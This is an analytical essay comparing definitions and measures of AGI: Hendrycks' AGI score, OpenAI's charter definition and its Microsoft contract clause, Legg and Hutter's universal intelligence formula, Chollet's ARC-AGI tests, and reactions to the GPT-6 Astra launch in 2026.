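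Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded the main point. They write that a system scoring 90% with no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. They also set AGI at 100%, where all these rules agree, because each ability is capped at ten points and the average reaches 100% only if every ability earns all ten. Khoja's threshold of 95% is nearly as strict. A system could pass it with one ability slightly above half the human standard and the others at full marks, but not with a zero in any ability. The choice of rule therefore mainly affects how close today's systems seem to AGI.

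### No extra points above human level

Because the points for each ability are capped, the score also can't measure how far a system has gone beyond people. GPT-5 gets all ten points for mathematics. The best language models of 2025 could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but a model that could only just pass the calculus tests would get the same ten points, as would one that proved theorems no mathematician could. A system that only just matches a well-educated adult at everything and a superintelligence could both score 100%.

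The score, like Google DeepMind's ten faculties, can therefore show when a human-level stage begins but not when it ends. Hendrycks and his co-authors define superintelligence separately and propose no test for it.

Hendrycks and colleagues note that some powerful kinds of AI could arrive before AGI, including "recursive AI", which could do all the research needed to build better AI without human help. Such a system might still be unable to judge which of two piano notes is higher. The same might be true of a superintelligence, since their definition only requires it to surpass people in "virtually all" domains. It would then score 99%, so on a strict reading superintelligence would have arrived before AGI.

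### Whether human abilities carry over to machines

Psychologists derived the ten abilities from differences between people, and it isn't obvious that machines' abilities are structured the same way. Hendrycks and his co-authors partly acknowledge this. In humans, skill at on-the-spot reasoning tends to go with high scores on other cognitive tests, but they write that this correlation "does not necessarily hold for AI systems", and they give reasoning no extra weight. They can also reply that they need the theory only as a checklist. If a machine can't remember what somebody told it yesterday, it lacks something people have, whatever explains the correlations between human abilities.

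That is a good defence of the list, but a weaker one of the tests. A short test works for people because somebody who can do the sampled tasks can usually do similar ones, but models are less predictable. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when they get a description in words rather than the picture. The matrices, which mainly measure reasoning in people, therefore seem to have measured visual perception as well in the models of 2025. An engineer also found that models did much worse on puzzles that were logically the same but larger, a change that people would hardly notice.

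Hendrycks and his co-authors partly allow for this. They split the points for induction equally between verbal and visual puzzles, and they ask testers to rephrase questions and not to treat a good result on one dataset as proof of an ability. But separate verbal and visual tests only help once somebody has noticed that models do much worse on one than the other.

There is some evidence that machine abilities are correlated too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in training. Models that are good at one thing are therefore often good at others. This may only be because some models are bigger, though, and it doesn't show that the same ten abilities underlie their performance.

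A list based on differences between people may also leave out things that everybody can do. If all people did something equally well, their scores wouldn't vary, and factor analysis couldn't detect the ability behind it. Todd guesses that even a score of 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some of the missing abilities are hard to test. He thought AI was still worse than almost all people at tasks such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom and running a vending machine while somebody tries to scam it, which aren't much like the items on the list.

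### Whether the ten abilities deserve equal weight

Equal weights produce some strange results. Speed counts as much as mathematics, and moving a mouse pointer quickly earns one point, the same as planning. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that equal weights favour breadth and that nobody knows which abilities matter most in a machine, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

Changing the weights affects the total fairly little. Counting memory storage twice would lower GPT-5's total from 57% to 52%, and counting mathematics twice would raise it to 61%. Doubling any other ability gives a result within this range. Leaving out speed, which Burnell and colleagues would measure separately, gives 60%. A system that scored full marks on every ability would total 100% under any weights.

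### Notes and long contexts in place of memory

The score of zero for memory storage depends on how it is tested. Testers must present the material in one session and ask about it in a new one, often after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, with external tools switched off. This keeps a model from passing simply by holding the material in its context window, the text it can take in at once.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions". A long context can stand in for memory storage, and internet search for reliable recall. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. The essay *Continual Learning* points out that information disappears once the context overflows, giving the example of a home robot that doesn't remember which plants it watered last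 week. Hendrycks and his co-authors would prefer a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights (the numbers set during training) as the model gains experience.

However, people also rely on diaries and calendars, and they are better at mathematics with a pencil and paper, as a commenter on Todd's essay observes. Google DeepMind's researchers would include a system's harness in the test. Whether to include it depends on what the score is for. People take memory tests without their notebooks, so when comparing abilities it is fair to test a machine without its notes. But if a machine with a file of notes could do everything over several months that a person with a good memory does, it would be hard to deny that it was generally intelligent just because its memories were in a file.

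The rule is also a little unclear about whether a system's own notes count as an external tool, because the example it gives is internet search. About six of the ten points for storage are for things a system could write down as text, such as a user's preferences, a procedure, a story or a phone number. If a version of GPT-5 earned all six by keeping notes, and testers allowed it, its average would rise from 57% to 63% and its geometric mean from 0% to 58%. Notes may not work that well in practice. In 2026, Todd still thought that AI systems were worse than almost all people at learning from experience that didn't fit into their context, which he put at about a week of experience.

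## OpenAI's economic definition and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike the AGI score, this definition has no list of required abilities, so a system with a very poor memory could still qualify if it did most work better than people.

### What each part requires

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system that works well only under close supervision. How autonomous a system is depends partly on how often it is allowed to fail. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) cites a measure on which the length of task that AI can do alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Most employers would want an accountant to be right more than 80% of the time.

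The plural "systems" is odd in a definition of general intelligence because, taken literally, it means a thousand narrow programs, one for each occupation, could together be an AGI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system". That wording requires a single system to do most of the work, which is probably what OpenAI also meant by the plural.

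OpenAI doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform. The natural baseline is people who do the job, since most adults can't, for example, audit a company. But that baseline could be the typical auditor or the best one. Morris and colleagues read the definition strictly, placing it at their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. It's also unclear whether a system outperforms a lawyer if it drafts slightly worse contracts at a hundredth of the price.

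"Economically valuable work" includes physical work, which Google DeepMind's levels and METR's definition leave out. It arguably also includes unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children. An AI that could do every desk job might therefore not meet OpenAI's definition.

The remaining term, "most", could be counted in tasks, occupations, hours or wages. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who all work the same hours, and an AI outperforms people at everything programmers and accountants do, but at nothing else.

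| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Distinct tasks | Does the AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 10 | $90 | 25 | yes |
| Accountants | 20 | $60 | 35 | yes |
| Nurses | 20 | $40 | 20 | no |
| Drivers | 20 | $25 | 8 | no |
| Cleaners | 30 | $15 | 12 | no |

The AI outperforms people at 60 of the 100 tasks. It also outperforms them in two of the five occupations, programming and accounting, whose workers earn $2,100 of the $3,850 that the whole workforce earns in an hour (55%) but work only 30% of the hours. It is therefore an AGI if we count tasks or wages, but not if we count occupations or hours. The choice of measure matters for real systems because the work that language models do best is mostly desk work, much of which is well paid.

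### Promises and money that depended on the definition

In the charter, OpenAI also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If "most" in the definition were counted leniently, that condition would be met earlier.

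The definition of AGI took on financial importance in July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement through OpenAI's announcements. In the first, OpenAI said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. It later explained that its nonprofit board, which then had six members, would decide when it had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system, as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI would therefore have decided a question in which it had a large stake.

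In December 2024, the news site The Information reported a more concrete test. According to its report, which Willison quotes and which relied on documents OpenAI had given to investors, a 2023 agreement provided that OpenAI would achieve AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* treats the profit test as an addition to the charter's definition, not a replacement for it.

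The companies' later announcements about the partnership do not give the $100 billion figure, so it rests on The Information's reporting. A Microsoft memo from January 2023, which came up in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI, gives some support for its size. The memo set a target return of $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, according to California Insider. The target would grow by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation. If the AGI test followed the same target, four such increases would have raised the threshold to about $191 billion, and a system that met the test in 2025 might have failed it in 2029.

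Profit is a poor measure of what a machine can do because it also depends on prices, costs and competitors. A company that sold a superintelligence at cost would make no profit. The reported wording requires only the ability to generate the profits, which avoids some of this problem but means that someone has to estimate what a system could earn. When the report came out, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

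### The expert panel and the 2026 revision

OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, but didn't explain who would choose the panel. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. The experts might have had to judge how well AI does people's jobs, how much money it could make, or both.

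Microsoft reportedly received about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which would be $10 billion a year on annual revenue of $50 billion. That arrangement would have ended if the panel verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to prefer a low bar for AGI, and Microsoft a high one, which is a good argument for using an outside panel and giving it a clear definition.

In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. The statement did not include the definition. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical summaries of an amended agreement. The summaries do not mention AGI or the panel.

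| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | through 2032, including models built after AGI | through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | until AGI | none |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | not mentioned |

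*Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) reports that the companies officially dropped the AGI clause and that there was no longer a panel. The published summaries are less explicit. They describe the revenue payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* calls this phrase an "apparent reference" to the clause. Willison also says the clause has ended, but presents this as his own interpretation.

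That reading is very probably right. Huxiu reports that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that the term AGI was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-related or spiritual concept. Huxiu also writes that the amendment replaced the AGI trigger with two fixed dates, which is a little misleading. The 2032 date was already in the October agreement, where it applied whether or not AGI arrived. In April, only the revenue share got a new end date, and exclusivity ended. It is also unclear from the summaries what happened to the research rights, the only remaining term that a panel's verdict could still have affected.

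By then, OpenAI's leaders had become less attached to the term. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to The Decoder. He and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set a target of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that means when the time came. In April 2026, Altman published new principles for the company that focused less on a future AGI than its charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

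### Testing AI on paid work

Researchers have tested AI only on samples of economically valuable work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built at OpenAI from tasks in 44 occupations, across the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks come from the representative work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience.

GDPval found that the best models of 2025 were "approaching industry experts" in the quality of their finished work, and that models were improving roughly linearly. The models did not yet outperform the experts, but that was a year ago, and the experts are a demanding baseline, since somebody with 14 years of experience is probably better than the typical person in the job. A model could do worse than these experts and still do better than many of the people it might replace.

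Even a very good result would cover only part of what the charter requires. The benchmark includes a majority of the work activities in its 44 occupations. If that majority were 60%, and a model beat the experts on 60% of what was tested, there would be evidence that it was better at only 36% of the activities in those occupations. It might also be better at the untested ones, but the benchmark couldn't show that, and it would show even less about other occupations.

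The benchmark is also weak evidence of autonomy. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that a person oversees the model when they assess whether it could do the tasks faster and more cheaply than experts. They also found that models did better with more context about the task, which someone has to collect in a real job. An AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own had more trouble. According to Huxiu, it lost $62,000 in four months, fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests too readily. One shop is limited evidence, but the AI running it had to decide what needed doing as well as do it.

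*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much remote work AI can automate. Hendrycks and Khoja worked on both this measure and the AGI score. The index leaves out work that people have to do in person. In the example economy, nurses, drivers and cleaners do that work, which makes up 70% of hours and 45% of wages. An AI with a perfect result on remote work would therefore be able to do "most" work as counted by wages, but not as counted by hours.

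### Does the definition track consequences?

The best reason to define AGI by work is that many of its consequences would come through work. If machines did most jobs better than people, they would greatly affect wages and who holds power, even if they still had some odd weaknesses. The definition also covers abilities that are hard to test separately, such as managing a contractor, because people get paid to use them.

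However, an AI that can do a job better than people may still not take it over. METR notes that the effects of AGI on jobs and wages would depend on regulation, how fast companies adopt it, and how fast the technology advances. The evidence so far is mixed. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI intensively were more likely to be adding staff, but it also reports that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected.

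Slow adoption is a serious problem for definitions based on economic effects, such as the profit test or the 10% economic growth proposed by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The charter's definition mostly avoids the problem because it only requires a system to outperform people. An AI that was better than every accountant would count even if the law still required a human to sign the accounts. But this also weakens the case for the definition, since AGI could then arrive years before most of its consequences.

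The choice between the charter's definition and the profit test could change the length of the human-level stage or eliminate it. Suppose AI outperforms people at most work in year 0, becomes superintelligent in year 3 and could first earn its developer $100 billion in year 5. The stage lasts three years under the charter's definition, but there is no such stage under the profit test, because AGI arrives two years after superintelligence.

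A harder problem for the charter's definition is that people's work changes as AI takes over parts of it. In the example, AI outperformed people at work that earned 55% of all wages. If competition from the AI cut the pay of programmers and accountants to a third, that work would earn 29% of wages, and the AI would no longer qualify, although it was as capable as before. If all 30 of them then retrained as nurses, the AI would not outperform people at any work they still did. By this measure, AI could keep taking over jobs without ever reaching "most", as long as people kept finding work that it did badly.

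One could instead use a fixed list, such as the work people did in 2018, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. AI then wouldn't fail the test just because its success had changed which work people do. But the list shouldn't be too old. Most people in 1800 worked on farms, and machines now do most of that work without being generally intelligent. A list from 2018 is much more varied, so it would test breadth better, but it would omit any new jobs in which people were still better than AI. If those jobs count too, the standard keeps rising, and AI might not meet it until it was close to superintelligence, which would make the human-level stage very short.

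## Universal intelligence and ARC-AGI: definitions that list no human skills

The AGI score depends on a list of human abilities, and OpenAI's definition depends on the work people do. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without either. They described it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula that could in principle rank a person, a rat and a chess program on one scale.

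In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to measuring intelligence by achievement alone. He argued that a machine may achieve a goal only because it has practised extensively or because its programmers already knew how. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, and designed a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, to test this.

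### Legg and Hutter's formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent answers with an action. Rewards take the place of instructions, as treats do for a dog, because a rat or a simple program couldn't follow an explanation of the task. The formula is:

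Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent: a rule that picks the next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ | an environment: a rule that gives the chances of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far |
| E | all the environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1 |
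| V(π, μ) | the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |
| Υ(π) | the agent's universal intelligence |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

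A toy case with three environments shows how the sum works. In Alternate, the agent gets a reward of 1/2^k in round k if its action differs from its previous one, so its total reward is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. In Slide, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a reward of 1/2^(k+4) in round k. It can also climb for no reward and slide down in the next round. Sliding down in round k gives a reward of 1/2^k. Resting forever gives a total of 1/16, and climbing at every opportunity gives 1/3. In Chess, a win gives a reward of 1. Alternate and Slide are adapted from Legg and Hutter's examples, but the complexities here are invented and much too small.

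The chess program does nothing in the other two games. The short-sighted agent considers only its next reward, while the planner looks further ahead. Neither can play chess. The table leaves out what the agents would lose while learning the rules.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program | Short-sighted agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
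| Slide | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Chess | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.0012** | **0.0322** | **0.0365** |

The planner's score is about 30 times the chess program's. Legg and Hutter likewise expect a very low score for Deep Blue, and most people would want that from a measure of general intelligence. But the chess program gets four times as much of its score from lying at the bottom of the slide as from winning at chess, which is harder to accept. Most human work is more complicated than chess, so any one job would have almost no weight in the measure.

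*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects weighting those environments by Occam's razor. The weights also depend on which computer runs the programs. If the computer had chess built in and needed only two bits to describe it, Chess would have a weight of 1/4 and the chess program would score about seven times as much as the planner. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the computer can change the ranking, but they expect the effect to be small for very capable agents if the computer is simple.

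### Why nobody can compute the score

An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it. One can find shorter and shorter programs, but in general can't prove that the latest is the shortest, because some of the remaining candidates may run forever and no general method can tell those apart from programs that just need more time. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the intelligence measure only "asymptotically computable" and acknowledge that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

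Legg and Hutter suggest running an agent in a large random sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time. The result would be an estimate that depends on the sample.

The highest possible score on this scale belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that is also impossible to compute, but no score is marked as human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, treats such "Universal AI" as the endpoint of machine intelligence. In 2007, Legg and Hutter thought it hard to know how well a person would do in complex environments, and wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms. We therefore can't use the formula to tell when a human-level stage begins.

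### Skill that money can buy

Legg and Hutter deliberately exclude the amount of computation an agent uses from their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They would even accept an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it did well in enough environments.

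Chollet thinks a system's intelligence should be judged by how it acquired its skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning, and can probably learn many other things. That inference fails for Deep Blue, because its programmers did the learning. Developers can also produce skill by training a system on large amounts of data. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

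Chollet's formula has the same basic structure for every task:

contribution of a task = value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

- The value is how much we care about the task, and the skill is the level that the system has to reach.
- Priors are the part of the solution that is already in the system before it starts to learn.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. A slow learner needs more of it.
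- Generalisation difficulty is how much the solution has to differ from the simplest one that would have worked perfectly in training, taking into account what the system started with.

A system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen range of tasks. Attempts that do not reach the required skill contribute zero.

Suppose two systems learn the same task equally well. For both, value and skill are 1, generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and priors are 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.4, so its contribution is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second needs 1.9, because it needs most things repeated several times, so its contribution is 0.5 / (0.1 + 1.9) = 0.25. By this definition, the first is four times as intelligent, even though they are equally skilled. This is a precise version of Bach's complaint that an intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet.

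The full formula isn't computable either, because Chollet also measures information by the length of the shortest program. He presents his definition as a useful guide for research and says others may be valid too.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. That doubt seems right, at least for AGI. Most patients would choose a surgeon who took twenty years to learn the operation over a brilliant student who hasn't learned it yet. A machine that had slowly learned nearly everything people do would change the world about as much as one that had learned it quickly. But the slow learner would have more trouble with new kinds of work, and people may keep moving into those.

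### The puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI is designed to keep priors and experience low and roughly equal for all test-takers, so that differences in results reflect how well they learn. It doesn't calculate Chollet's formula.

Each ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The same hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns the left grid of every pair into the right one. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. The tasks use no words or cultural symbols and assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which infants seem to have or develop without teaching. This consists of knowing that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and understanding small numbers and basic geometry.

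ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules, often with several steps. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. More than 400 untrained people tried the ARC-AGI-2 tasks as a check that each was solvable.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

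*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls ARC-AGI-3 the first major change of format since 2019. The puzzles are now small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but has to find out without instructions what the keys do and how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

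The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. An AI that beats the baseline earns a small bonus. The foundation's text caps the level score at 115%, although its formula would allow 132%. The score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

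Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, level 1 counts for 1/15 of the score and level 5 for 5/15. Suppose an AI matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, needs twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, which earns a quarter of the credit for each, and never finishes level 5. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 32%. Another AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. AIs that perform quite differently across levels can therefore get similar total scores.

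Only moves in the game count as actions. A model may compute without limit between them, so the score measures how much it learns from each move but not how much computation it needs. This is a serious omission for a test of efficiency, since *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

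### What "humans solve 100%" means

The ARC Prize Foundation reports that people can solve all the games. It tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games in San Francisco, and paid them $115 to $140 per session plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. Many games had six or more successful players.

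This shows that some ordinary people can solve each game without training, but a typical person might not be able to solve them all, since up to eight of the ten may have failed at a given game. The human baseline has a similar bias because it leaves out the people who gave up. For each level, it is the number of actions taken by a middling player among those who finished, such as the third best of five. A typical participant would therefore probably score well below 100%, and an AI that scored 100% would be better at these games than most of the people tested.

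### Scores up to July 2026

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | winner of the first competition | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | best result in that year's competition | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | leading general-purpose model | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | leading general-purpose model | 92.5% |
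| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |

The figures for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, are from a page named after the model that the ARC Prize Foundation published in July 2026. The competition results aren't directly comparable with the others, because competitors have much less computing power. For ARC-AGI-3, they get one graphics processor for nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

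AI systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and little more than one year to do well on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose sixtyfold in four months. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on it in September, depending on the harness.

### What the fast rise says about the tests

Part of the rise reflects a real change in the models. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answer without reasoning first still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, however much text they had learned from. Scores rose sharply with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-1 detected that change early, which is a point in its favour.

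But some of the skill may also have come from extensive training on similar tasks, which Chollet had warned about. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that models have practised extensively on ARC-like tasks, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. The private puzzles stay secret, but they are no longer very new to the model. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC-AGI does, although nobody had mentioned ARC-AGI or its colours. This is good evidence that the model was trained on ARC data, though it doesn't show how much this raised its score.

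Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but only 0.4% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so whatever it had learned from the grids did not carry over. The scores exaggerate the gap, because ARC-AGI-3 squares its efficiency measure, which gives inefficient play almost no credit, and because the ARC Prize Foundation tests models without a special harness. Even so, a system that could learn any new skill as efficiently as a person shouldn't score so much lower on the games.

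The harness results are harder to interpret. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built for ARC-AGI-3. In another game, it scored 0% either way. The foundation concludes that special harnesses don't make models more general, which seems right. It also concludes that models can see the grids well enough, which is less certain, because the harness let the model analyse the game's history with code, and this may have made up for poor vision. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3.

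*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that ARC may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. Models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months, which makes this objection more plausible, because few people would say that models went from almost no general intelligence to nearly complete general intelligence in that time.

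ARC is more convincing as evidence that a system is not an AGI than as evidence that it is one. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If ordinary people can learn a game in ten minutes and a machine can't, the machine doesn't meet that definition. A machine that learns the game as quickly has passed only one test, and the evidence would be stronger if the foundation kept looking for new tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, and stopped finding any. That would be close to Legg's proposal to have teams spend months searching for a weak point.

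### Whether humans are general

By either definition, people are less general than they might seem. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain is set up to process information from human senses. People would do well in very simple environments, but many other environments would look like noise to them.

Chollet goes further and calls human intelligence highly specialised. He compares it to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved to run on the savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but they are useless in most of the universe. Likewise, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they are worse at finding the longest route than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They can pack shapes in two dimensions, struggle in three and can't do it in four.

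Chollet concludes that a single scale for all possible minds makes no sense, and rejects the one Legg and Hutter proposed. He would measure machines on the range of tasks that matter to people. People are general by that standard only because people chose the range. ARC-AGI lists no human skills, but its designers still use human core knowledge and keep only games that people can solve.

### Whether generality exists apart from a choice of tasks

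Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until one has specified the tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. His simplest proof takes a system that is good at one task and bad at another. The system passes if only the first task ever comes up and fails if only the second does. The proof is correct but not very informative, because a single task is not a test of generality.

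He also argues that a tiny change in how often tasks come up can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. This is true only of systems already close to the permitted failure rate. Suppose an AGI may fail at up to 10% of tasks. If a system fails at 8%, replacing 3% of the tasks with one it can't do raises its failure rate to 10.8%, and it no longer qualifies. If it fails at none of the tasks that come up, more than 10% of them would have to change before it stopped qualifying. Majumdar's proof covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate, although he describes them as "arbitrarily small".

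Legg and Hutter's measure also depends on a choice of tasks, though a less human-centred one. If every conceivable problem counted equally, no learning method would do better on average than any other, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Their formula can rank agents because it gives more weight to simple environments.

Another of Majumdar's results suggests a partial solution, though someone still has to choose the list of tasks. He shows that, for a finite list, the lowest average a system can get under any weighting is its score on its worst task. A system that reaches the required standard on every task therefore also reaches it on average, whatever the weights. How often each task comes up matters only for systems that still fail at some task, which includes all the systems tested so far.

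## GPT-6 Astra judged by each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within days two prominent people had said that AGI was here. Neither named a test Astra had passed that would qualify it as AGI. Astra easily meets the loosest definitions, but the results published around its launch aren't enough to show whether it meets most of the others.

### The claims of September 2026

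Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him telling reporters that "for me personally, I do think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves. He was less definite in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but told Fortune (2026) that it had come in bits and pieces.

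Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less cautious, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). This financial interest doesn't make Huang wrong, but he offered no evidence that would outweigh it.

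Jensen Huang had declared AGI twice before, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. In March he defined it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that this remains hypothetical until one person with a model, or an AI agent alone, builds such a business.

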